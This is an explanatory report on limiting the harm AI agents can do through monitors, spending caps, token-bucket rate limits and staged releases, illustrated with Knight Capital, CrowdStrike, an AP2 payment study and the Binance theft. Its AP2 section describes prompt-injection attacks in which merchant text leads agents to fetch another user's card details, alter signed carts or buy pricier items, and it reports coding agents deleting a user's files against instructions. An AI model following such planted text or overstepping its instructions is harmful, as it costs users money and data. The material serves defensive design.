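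A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the one we want. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks of information work this way, because they cannot enforce the exact rule. A stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids everything. The refund cap is a rule of this kind that blocks fairly few harmless actions. It limits direct loss through L, but it sometimes blocks a refund for a customer whose lamp really did break. For email, the rules that clearly imply little harm leave the agent very little freedom, such as a choice among approved messages.

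*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to agents that call tools. A gate with a fixed set of rules can enforce exactly those safety properties that its memory can track, provided it gets correct answers to any yes-or-no questions its rules depend on. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient needs only a counter and a trustworthy clock. A ban on sending personal data to unapproved recipients needs a correct answer to whether a text contains personal data, and in practice the judge that supplies that answer can be wrong.

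Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious. When the target was to miss at most 5% of the malicious instructions, the calibration method set every judge to block everything. At a target of 10%, a judge running Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed about 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. Part of this caution comes from the small sample, and the judges saw no surrounding conversation, so a judge in a real system might do considerably better. It would still make mistakes, unlike a counter that adds up dollar amounts.

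Counters that only go up also make it easier to check a policy for basic errors. Ray proves that for a broad class of rules built from these counters, a program can determine whether the rules could ever block anything. If the rules may use two counters that can also go down, no program can determine this in every case.

Existing tools have similar limits. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that runtime monitors can guarantee safety only for the next step or a few steps. It finds no system that reliably ensures, at scale, that a task made up of safe actions is itself safe.

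### Bounds that rest on a fallback or an estimate

Two guarantees published in 2026 extend the cap to settings where refusing an action has drawbacks or the true cost is unknown. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) applies a budget to a simulated car. At each step, a learned driving program proposes an action with a safety cost, which rises as the car gets too close to other vehicles. A filter compares that cost with a threshold, which is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left, reduced in dense or changing traffic. If the cost exceeds the threshold, the filter substitutes a fallback action.

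The theorem guarantees that the total cost stays within the budget if two conditions hold. At every step, some fallback must cost no more than that step's threshold, and the thresholds must add up to no more than the budget, apart from a small rounding allowance. Tomashevskiy's own formula can violate the second condition. With a budget of 10 over ten steps, the first threshold is about 1. If the first nine steps cost nothing, the last threshold is about 10, and all ten thresholds add up to about 29. By the same induction as for the cap, the total cost still stays within the budget, because no step can cost more than what remains.

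The fallback condition is harder to do without. The shop's gate can refuse a refund without spending anything, but a car in traffic has no equally safe option, since braking can be dangerous too. Refusing some tool calls can also do harm. If a release has replaced half of the website's files, refusing the next call may leave the checkout page broken.

Across four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The theorem does not rule out the remaining collisions, because it limits a score for closeness to other vehicles and provides no L to connect that score with crashes.

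*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts the estimated harm of each call against a budget. The estimate is the probability that the call is wrong multiplied by the seriousness of the error, rated from 0 to 1. A refund with a 2% chance of being wrong and a seriousness of 0.3 would add 0.006 to the total. If a call would take the total above the budget, the system sends it to a further check, a trial run in an isolated copy, or a person for approval instead of running it directly.

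The expected harm from calls that run directly is guaranteed to be at most the budget, provided each call's estimate is at least as large as its true expected harm given the information available at that step. The proof replaces each step's expected harm with its estimate and adds up the results. L is 1 by construction, so whether the guarantee holds depends entirely on the estimates.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of 20-step tasks, the harm estimate was too low on 54% of the steps that ran directly. This is expected, since an estimate that is right on average will often be too low. The errors largely canceled out, and actual harm from these steps exceeded the budget by 10% at a tight setting and 2% at a looser one. However, about half of all the harm came from calls that the system sent for checking, and the budget does not cover those calls.

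The budget also raised the share of tasks containing a serious harmful error from 7.0% to 11.8%, with the same amount of computing used for checks. Once the budget ran out, the system used its checks on low-risk calls late in the task. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each kind of check works instead of measuring it, so the exact figures may not apply to real agents. Even where the premise holds, a limit on expected harm permits rare disasters, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst outcome adds only 0.001 to the total.

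### Attempts to measure impact directly

An older line of research tried to avoid listing harms by penalizing an agent for how much it changed its surroundings. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracted such a penalty from a learning agent's reward. Earlier methods had checked only whether the agent could get back to its starting point, so they gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages, over all possible situations, how much harder each is to reach from the current situation than from a baseline.

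The choice of baseline strongly affected how agents behaved. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt put the vase back afterward to be smashed, because that would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

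*Attainable utility preservation*, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaced the list of situations with a set of other goals. It penalizes an action for raising or lowering the agent's ability to achieve those goals. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents using either measure avoided the known bad behaviors, but the tests took place in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) concludes that such measures remain limited to simple environments because they need to observe the state of the world. For the shop, that state would include what each customer believes after reading an email.

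Parts of the idea appear in other work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of attainable utility preservation as one of five separate objectives in a proof that an agent will accept correction and shutdown. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the other goals in that method with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts the penalty after each observed failure to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a target. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), work on side effects in language-model agents has mostly moved to tests that emulate risky tools and to guards outside the model, including one that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

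## Capping what an agent can spend

How well a spending cap protects the shop depends on which payments count toward it, when the total resets, and which program keeps the total. A poor choice on any of these can let the agent spend several times the intended amount.

### Per payment or in total

Suppose the shop limits each refund to $200, and the agent can make ten refunds a minute. The agent can then pay out $2,000 a minute, or $120,000 an hour, without exceeding the limit. It can also split a large refund, returning the price of a $600 table in three parts. To prevent splitting, the gate has to apply the $200 limit to the total refunded on each order. The agent can still pay out $120,000 an hour by moving from one order to the next.

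The shop therefore also needs a cumulative cap, say $2,000 a day. The limit per refund is still useful because it stops one misread order from using up more than a tenth of the daily cap.

A spending limit can likewise apply to each recipient or to all recipients together. Suppose the shop also gives the agent a payment card to buy a replacement lamp from another merchant when the shop has run out. A limit of $500 for each of four merchants allows $2,000 in total. Adding a fifth merchant raises the total to $2,500, even though the limit for each merchant is still $500. Dakota, a payments company, refuses to add a recipient to an agent's list unless the rule also contains an overall limit. It applies the same requirement when one recipient replaces another, because the new one starts with an unused budget.

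### When the total resets

A cap per calendar day resets at midnight. An agent can refund $2,000 in the last minute of one day and another $2,000 in the first minute of the next, so the shop loses $4,000 in two minutes. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a guide to the payment cards that Stripe issues, all date-based periods start at midnight UTC, which is seven or eight in the evening in New York. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* says the same limits apply over "a rolling period", which could lead a reader to expect more protection than a calendar reset gives.

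A rolling window solves the midnight problem. Before each refund, the gate adds up everything it approved in the previous 24 hours and refuses the refund if the new total would exceed $2,000. No 24-hour period can then total more than $2,000, because when the gate approved the last refund in that period, the total it checked included all the earlier ones. The gate has to store the time and amount of each refund instead of a single number, and it needs a clock that the agent can't change.

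A rolling cap of $2,000 a day still lets the agent spend $60,000 in 30 days. If the shop could not afford to lose that much, it also needs a 30-day cap below $60,000.

### Payments that arrive together

Neither kind of window helps if the gate checks several refunds at once. Suppose the agent has already refunded $1,800 and sends 25 more requests for $200 in parallel. If the gate reads the total for all 25 before recording any of them, each check adds $200 to $1,800, gets exactly the $2,000 limit, and passes. The shop pays out another $5,000, bringing the day's total to $6,800.

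The gate can prevent this by reserving the money before it pays:

1. It locks the total, so that no other request can read or change it.
2. If the refund fits under the cap, it adds the amount to the total as a reservation. Otherwise it refuses. It then releases the lock.
3. It sends an approved refund to the payment service.
4. If the service reports that the payment failed, the gate removes the reservation. If the service reports success, or does not answer, the reservation stays.

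In the example, the first refund brings the total to $2,000 and the gate blocks the other 24. The rule about missing answers matters because a payment can go through even if the confirmation gets lost. If the gate then canceled the reservation, the agent could spend the same money twice.

*Token Budgets* measured this failure in agents' spending on language models. Sub-agents overspent in all 30 runs when they shared a total without a lock, and in none when the counter was properly locked. The same pattern accounts for 11 of the 110 entries in the paper's catalog of budget problems in agent software.

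An agent can still exceed its cap if the system counts only completed payments. *APEX* (2026), a system that checks agents' payments for access to online services, calculates the day's spending from payments recorded as settled or used. Unless the software also handles requests one at a time, two requests that arrive before either settles could together exceed the cap, because neither would be counted when the other is checked. Dakota avoids a similar gap by counting scheduled payments before they go out, against the budget for the period in which they are due.

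### Which program keeps the count

The shop's gate can compare a refund with an order, but it misses refunds that released code issues using the server's key. A cap at the payment service would count those refunds too, provided the same key can't be used to raise the cap.

Agents can also exceed caps set at a bank or card issuer. Stripe may take up to 30 seconds to add a purchase to a card's total. An agent making ten $200 purchases a minute could exceed the limit by $1,000 in that time, and an agent that buys in parallel could exceed it by more. The final charge can also be higher than the amount Stripe approved, because a merchant may add a tip or fee later. In one of Stripe's examples, the approved amount is $75 and the merchant collects $92.

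A business can have Stripe consult its own software before each purchase, so that the decision is based on the order as well as the amount. If the software doesn't respond within the default limit of two seconds, Stripe applies the card's standing rules, so those rules need to be strict enough to work alone. Stripe limits a new card to $500 a day if the business sets no limit.

A limit on one card does little if the agent can get another. Stripe carries a card's limit over to its replacements, and a limit on a cardholder covers all of that cardholder's cards. But Stripe lets some businesses ask an agent to create cards and cardholders. An agent with that permission could, in principle, give itself a fresh budget by creating a new cardholder, so the shop should not give the buying agent that permission.

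### Limits in x402

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced the x402 protocol in May 2025 so that software could pay for web services as it uses them. A website answers a request with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent signs a payment in digital currency and sends the request again.

Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company that supports x402, lists two ways to pay. Under "exact", the agent pays a fixed amount. Under "upto", it authorizes a maximum and the merchant charges for what the agent actually used. Both limit how much the agent can spend with one signature. The x402 specification treats the buyer's budget management as out of scope, so a cap on total spending across payments has to come from the wallet or from the platform that runs the agent.

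*Create a payment session*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a session with an expiry time and an optional budget. AWS denies further payments once either limit is reached. According to AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026), the check runs in AWS's infrastructure, outside the agent's reasoning. The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* reports that the service now also supports "upto" payments. The agent signs these before the final charge is known, so a safe budget has to reserve the full maximum for each one.

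A spending cap can protect the buyer and still leave the merchant with a loss. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, sent 50 parallel requests against a single "upto" allowance. The merchant served all 50, but only 4 of the payments settled, so the buyer stayed within the allowance and the merchant went unpaid for the other 46. To prevent this, Ling and colleagues require the merchant to wait until the payment is confirmed or the money is locked before providing any costly service.

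They also found that an x402 signature fixes the amount and the payee but not the item, so a buyer can sometimes use a payment for one item to get a different one at the same price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties each payment to a particular cart.

### How AP2 works

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), version 0.2 came out in April 2026 and added purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2 in late August. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is continuing work on the standard.

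AP2 authorizes purchases with *mandates*, which are signed digital documents. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how much it pays, to whom and from which account. An *open* mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to choose, while a *closed* one approves a finished cart. AP2 calls the limits *constraints*. Suppose the shop's owner wants a replacement lamp for at most $150 and will be away. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes as follows:

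1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, including the $150 limit.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows the mandates to the owner and obtains a signature. The mandates name the agent's signing key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The owner leaves. The agent chooses a lamp, and the merchant signs a description of the cart.
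4. The agent creates closed mandates for that cart and signs them. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the cart, so nobody can apply the payment to a different one.
5. The owner's wallet checks the payment against the payment constraints and, if it fits, issues a payment token. The merchant checks the cart against the checkout constraints.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, takes the payment and returns a receipt.

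If the owner is present, the agent doesn't need open mandates, because the owner sees the finished cart and approves it directly.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the constraints on payments, and the wider documentation adds those on the cart. The main ones are:

| Constraint | What the wallet or merchant checks | What still goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | This payment is between a minimum and a maximum | A poor purchase at a permitted price |
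| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate is within a total | Any use of the money up to the total |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed, and the agent has not bought too often | Regular purchases that nobody needs |
| Allowed payees | The recipient is on a list | A bad choice from a listed merchant |
| Line items | The cart holds only acceptable items, in the right quantities | The most expensive acceptable item |

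The budget constraint is a running total of the kind the cap theorem covers. It lasts as long as the mandate, so an agent can't exploit a midnight reset. It is weaker against parallel purchases. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* forbids the shopping agent to sign a second purchase under an open mandate until a receipt has rejected the first, but it relies on the agent's "non-deterministic portion", the language model, to follow this rule. Wallets and payment processors may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. If planted text leads the model to break the rule, several purchases could each pass a check meant for one.

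The units are also unclear. The amount range is defined in whole cents, but the example beside it has a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. The budget's definition includes a currency but doesn't specify whether the amount is in dollars or cents. If one developer writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another developer's wallet reads that number as dollars, the cap becomes $100,000.

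AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and they tell developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. They argue that even if planted text leads an agent to a bad purchase, checking the constraints ensures that "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded." The financial bound follows from the cap theorem if someone sets a budget and the wallet keeps a correct total. "Logical" impacts, which presumably include buying the wrong thing, are harder to bound this way.

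### Tests of AP2's claim

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), the first published study of prompt injection against AP2, pointed out that the protocol controls what the agent executes but not how it decides. The experiment was small, with ten trials of a single shoe purchase.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test on version 0.2. They ran Google's sample system unmodified, with an honest user and a dishonest merchant who could write anything in a product description. They tried three kinds of attack:

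| Misleading text | Result that counted as success | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction about payment details | The agent fetched another user's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| An instruction about the cart | The signed cart had an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| A false claim about stock or a product's successor | The agent recommended a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

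The first attack exposed a label for another user's card, such as its brand and last four digits, but did not change a purchase. The agent looks up cards before any cart or mandate exists, so no constraint could have applied. The harm would also have counted as zero against a spending cap. Google accepted the problem as a bug of moderate severity.

These rates come from attacks that the researchers had already improved. Rewording raised the first attack's success rate from 32% to 90% and the second's from 14% to 56%. The third attack worked in 1.2% of trials on Claude Opus 5, 23.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 41.1% on GPT-5.5 and 61.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training can therefore probably reduce the problem, but paying for a stronger model may not, since the attack worked more often on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on Flash-Lite.

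How the text reached the assistant also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve trials when it read the claim on a web page.

Part of the weakness came from how Google set up its samples. The sample agent for users who are present leaves out the constraints, and AP2's software finds no violation in an empty list. The user can act as a check in this mode because they see the cart before approving it, and a careful user might notice an extra item. But after a false claim about stock, the user has little reason to object, because the cart contains a real product at its real price.

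The sample agent for purchases made while the user is absent does fill in a list of payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied those two checks to manipulated purchases from 27 model versions from various companies. The results are more favorable to AP2 than the attack rates suggest. The list rejected all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A maximum equal to the requested price rejected all 534 inflated charges and all 567 switches to a more expensive product. It accepted all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item because their totals had not changed, and a generous maximum would also have accepted the more expensive products. The researchers have not yet run the third attack live against this agent.

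A proposed defense called A-VIP adds three main checks outside the model. The wallet looks up payment details only for the person who is logged in, whatever name the agent supplies. A program compares the signed cart with a record of what the merchant displayed. If the user has set no budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product, the program prompts the user to confirm.

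The first two checks blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchase. The comparison with the display caught none of the 68 carts that the third attack altered, because they matched the display exactly. The confirmation request covered all 68, but it protects only users who read it.

Aviv and colleagues looked at AP2 more broadly and listed 48 threats, eight of which they rated as high risk in at least one type of deployment. One of the eight is text that misleads the agent before anyone signs. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built themselves, because they could not find a complete public deployment to test. These studies therefore show that the attacks are possible, but give little evidence of how often they would cost real buyers money.

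### The wrong purchase within budget

Suppose the owner budgets $150 for each replacement lamp and would have wanted one that costs $90. If the agent buys a $140 lamp instead, the owner loses $50, and the purchase still passes every spending check. After 20 such purchases the owner has lost $1,000, more than a third of the money spent, even though each payment was $10 under the limit.

A-VIP would not ask for confirmation before buying the $140 lamp, because it treats a stated budget as permission to spend that much. In a test with 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products, it asked for confirmation in all 16 cases without a budget and in none of the 8 with one. Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget removes the needless questions and leaves the protection intact. The protection seems to remain only for purchases above the budget.

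The owner could lower the budget to $100, which would limit the overspending on a $90 lamp to $10. But if the price rose to $105, the agent could not buy the lamp. The line-items constraint is more precise. If the owner lists only the $90 lamp as acceptable, the agent can't switch to the $140 one. But the owner then has to choose the lamp in advance, which was part of the agent's job.

A cap on the total has a similar weakness, because it must allow normal spending. If the shop pays $1,500 in justified refunds on a normal day, a cap of $2,000 would let the agent pay that $1,500 to customers whose lamps arrived intact instead.

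## Limiting the rate of messages, deletions and software releases

A spending cap can't limit emails, deletions and website releases because they have no price, so the shop has to limit their rate instead. A rate limit is meant to slow the agent enough for someone to notice a problem and stop it while the damage is still small.

### How a token bucket works

A limit of 50 emails per clock hour has the same weakness as a spending cap that resets at midnight, because the agent can send 50 emails at 9:59 and another 50 at 10:00. Many systems use a *token bucket* instead. The gate keeps a count of tokens, which rises at a steady rate r up to a capacity b and falls by one with each call. If less than one token is left, the gate refuses the call or makes it wait.

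Suppose the shop sets b to 20 emails and r to 10 an hour. At nine the bucket is full. A delivery van breaks down, and the agent sends 18 apologies at once, leaving 2 tokens. By half past nine the gate has added 5 more, so the agent can send up to 7 emails. Overnight the bucket fills to 20 tokens and stops there, so even after a quiet night the agent can send at most 20 emails at once. The gate needs to store only the number of tokens and the time it last updated that number.

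At most b + rT calls can pass in any period of length T. The bucket holds at most b tokens at the start of the period, the gate adds at most rT during it, and each call uses one token from a count that never falls below zero. As with a spending cap, the gate has to check the count and subtract the token in a single step.

A token bucket described as "50 an hour" may allow 100 emails in an hour. If its capacity b and hourly refill r are both 50, the agent can send 50 emails immediately from a full bucket and another 50 as tokens arrive during the hour. To guarantee at most 50 emails in any hour, b and r must add up to 50 or less, for example 20 and 30.

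### From a rate to a loss

*Detection time*, T, is the time from the first harmful call until someone or something stops the agent. If one call can do at most h of harm, the agent can do at most (b + rT) × h of harm before it is stopped.

With b = 20, r = 10 an hour and a detection time of 6 hours, the agent can send 80 emails. If the worst email promises a customer $500 that the shop doesn't owe, the loss is at most $40,000. Changing one number at a time gives the following results:

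| Change | Emails before the stop | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | $40,000 |
| Capacity of 10 instead of 20 | 70 | $35,000 |
| Refill of 5 an hour instead of 10 | 50 | $25,000 |
| Detection after 1 hour instead of 6 | 30 | $15,000 |
| Trouble starts on Friday at 6 p.m. and staff stop it on Monday at 9 a.m. | 650 | $325,000 |

Faster detection helps most here, but even with an instant reaction, the agent may already have sent its first 20 emails, which could cost $10,000.

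The shop chooses b and r, but it has to guess T, the time staff will take to notice a problem, and the last row shows how wrong that guess can be. The shop can make T more reliable by having the gate refuse all emails unless a member of staff has reviewed a sample in the past six hours. This solves the weekend problem, but the reviewer could still miss a false message that looks normal. If nobody ever notices the problem, b + rT keeps growing, and only a limit on the total number of emails would cap it.

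A lower rate can also make detection slower. Suppose one in ten people who receive a bad email complains, and staff investigate after the third complaint. It takes about 30 bad emails on average to produce three complaints, whether the agent sends them in a minute or a day, so a rate limit doesn't reduce that number. It does reduce how many more emails go out while the complaints are on their way and someone works out how to turn the agent off. If this takes an hour, an agent sending 1,000 emails an hour adds 1,000 to the total, and one sending 10 an hour adds 10.

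The bound depends on h. If one email could commit the shop to $5 million, for instance by accepting a supplier's contract, the same settings would give a bound of $400 million, which is too high to be useful to the operator. Even a limit of one email would leave a bound of $5 million.

### Releasing a change in stages

One call to `deploy` can affect every visitor, so a limit of one release a day does little to limit the harm. In a *staged release*, the release pipeline first shows the change to a small share of visitors, then to more if nothing goes wrong.

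Suppose the shop has 400,000 visitors a day, or about 16,700 an hour if they arrive evenly. A faulty change shown to 1% of visitors reaches about 167 people in an hour, instead of the roughly 16,700 it would reach at full release.

The smaller number applies only if someone or something catches the fault before the next stage. Suppose the pipeline releases to 1% of visitors for the first hour, 10% for the second and everyone after that, but detection takes six hours. The fault then reaches about 68,500 visitors, which isn't much better than the 100,000 without stages. If the 1% stage had lasted all six hours, the fault would have reached 1,000. The first stage therefore needs to last at least as long as detection.

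Small stages also often miss small faults. If 3% of visitors normally buy something, about 5 of the 167 should place an order. A checkout page that fails for everyone would produce no orders, which would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of such hours, so an automatic check could reasonably stop the release. But a fault that spoils one order in 50 has only about a 10% chance of affecting any orders in the first stage. At full release it would spoil about 10 an hour.

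Staged release cannot catch faults that appear only after the last stage. The change might contain a wrongly priced sale that starts on Saturday, or a fault that crashes the server only when all visitors use the new page at once. Either would go unnoticed at the 1% and 10% stages and then reach 16,700 people an hour. An agent following planted instructions could deliberately delay a fault by making the code check the date, so staged release protects the shop better against mistakes than against sabotage.

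Counting visitors also leaves out damage to anything they share. Code that deletes the customer database only has to run once, for one visitor in the first stage, to affect every customer.

### Knight Capital's release of August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, released new software in stages in the summer of 2012 but still lost more than $460 million in one morning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the loss in an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

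According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. The new software was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting on each order, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

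From July 27, technicians copied the new software to a few servers at a time, but one of them missed the last of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Releasing the software in stages could not have revealed the problem, because orders carrying the flag were not due to arrive until August 1, when the New York Stock Exchange started a new trading program. That morning seven servers handled these orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending orders for trades that Knight had already completed. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

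The average loss was about $115 per trade, so the total was large because there were so many trades. A rate limit handles this sort of failure well. At Knight's average pace of roughly 1,500 trades a second, an automatic stop set at 10,000 trades would have triggered after about seven seconds.

Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected many of the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million a second. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

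From 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so they didn't shorten the detection time.

The attempted repair then made things worse. Knight had no procedure for halting the program, so its technicians looked for the fault while it was still sending orders. The SEC found that they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg too, so further orders carrying the flag triggered it there as well. AI agents can also make an error worse while trying to fix it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup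 and wiped it while trying to undo an error. When something goes wrong, the shop should therefore make the gate refuse every call before staff look for the cause.

The SEC also criticized Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Such a control would have shown that 212 orders had entered and millions had left. The shop could use the same idea by allowing, say, two emails for each customer message. This limit would rise automatically on busy days, but someone who wanted the agent to send more emails could also raise it by writing to the shop many times.

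### The market access rule

US law already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, and Knight had to comply from July 2011. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, above a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

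In the shop's terms, this amounts to a cap on the total, a limit per call and something close to a rate limit. The rule also requires these checks before an order reaches the market. Knight's monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, when the firm could only sell the shares, usually at a loss.

Knight's case is a good argument for the rule, but it also shows that a firm's controls can miss the important orders. One of Knight's controls limited how far an order's price could be from the best current price. It allowed a difference of up to 9.5% and didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened. All 212 orders were of this kind. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

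Similar gaps have persisted. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits and firms that leave some types of order out of their checks. The shop would make the second mistake if it counted emails sent through `send_email` but not those the website sends automatically, because a release can change what the website sends.

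### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages. Unlike Knight's fault, which appeared only after the last stage, this one would have been obvious in a first stage.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis of August 2024 explains that the update made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers could no longer start properly, so they could not receive the correction, and people had to repair them by hand.

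A limit on the number of releases would not have helped in the CrowdStrike incident, because a single update did all the damage. Releasing that update in stages would probably have greatly reduced the damage, since affected computers crashed soon after receiving it. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike let customers hold back new versions of the Falcon program, but it sent this type of update, which describes newly discovered methods of attack, to everyone at once. It did so because customers are exposed to a new attack until they receive the update. After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing these updates in stages as well.

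### Deletions that outrun the operator

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to respond and CrowdStrike's had 78, but a coding agent can do its damage before anyone looks at the screen. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar covered the story in *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, but the post is no longer on Reddit, and all the details come from this one developer.

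Antipov reports that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten tasks in the same project had gone well before one that involved rebuilding a test copy. The copy included 614 folders that were actually pointers to the live files, and the agent followed them while clearing it out. It deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. The deleted files included the saved history that the developer could otherwise have used to restore the project.

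A limit on tool calls would probably not have helped. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an error in a cleanup script the agent had written caused the deletions. The limit may have counted only one call, the one that started the script. A useful limit would have to count deleted files somewhere that a script can't avoid, such as in the operating system.

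If the operating system had allowed only 100 deletions a minute, a developer who checked after half an hour would have found about 3,000 files missing. But the intended cleanup of 7,300 files would have taken 73 minutes instead of a few seconds, which most developers wouldn't accept. When the size of a job is known beforehand, a limit on the total is better. With a limit of 7,500 files, the cleanup could have run at full speed, and the agent would have deleted at most 7,500 live files instead of 48,218. Delaying the permanent erasure of files would have protected more of them, if the delay had also covered the saved history.

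### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, human attackers with stolen credentials took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They had also used one of Binance's internal AI tools, but this was not a case of an AI agent going wrong. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. The theft shows how fast money can leave through a system that is supposed to make payments.

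*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the exchange's incident report. The attackers got an engineer to download malware disguised as a coding test for a new job. On October 20 they used the engineer's computer and the AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a script against the service that signs payments from Binance's wallets, and 233.46 million XRP, a digital currency, left five wallets in four minutes.

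Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, mentions no limits on the signing service. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains that exchanges keep money for withdrawals in online wallets that can pay out without a person's approval, because customers want their money quickly. If the service had a cap or a rate limit, it was too high to prevent these losses, or the attackers got around it.

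A limit in the service could have helped only if the attackers needed the service to sign payments. FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese version of an analysis by the security firm Blockaid, states that they had a copy of a wallet's private key, which would have let them sign payments on their own computers. Binance found no evidence that a key had leaked, and TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* points to the signing systems instead. This second account is more likely because the later incident report fits it.

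Even a strict limit might have failed to protect Binance's largest wallet on the Ethereum network, which held more than $2.5 billion. An Ethereum wallet can sign an instruction that gives a program control of the wallet. Each instruction must carry the number of the wallet's next transaction, which kept changing because the wallet was constantly paying customers. According to Donnelly, the attackers got around this by submitting 50 signed copies with consecutive numbers, one of which matched. Less than four minutes later, a single transaction moved about $2.53 billion.

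The instruction transferred no money, so a spending cap would have counted it as zero spending. Fifty signatures would also have been a small number for a wallet that had made almost 19 million outgoing transactions. If the signatures did come from the service, a simpler restriction would have stopped this step by letting the service sign payments but never an instruction that hands over the wallet.

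Blockaid's system raised an alert within two minutes of the largest transfer, but Blockaid is an outside firm and its alert could not shut down Binance's signing service. Over the next 12 minutes, another ten wallets sent money to the same address. The first transfers had started at 20:05 UTC, 19 minutes before the largest one. A person was unlikely to act in that time, but an automatic stop triggered by the XRP leaving might have saved the $2.5 billion.

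### Choosing the limit

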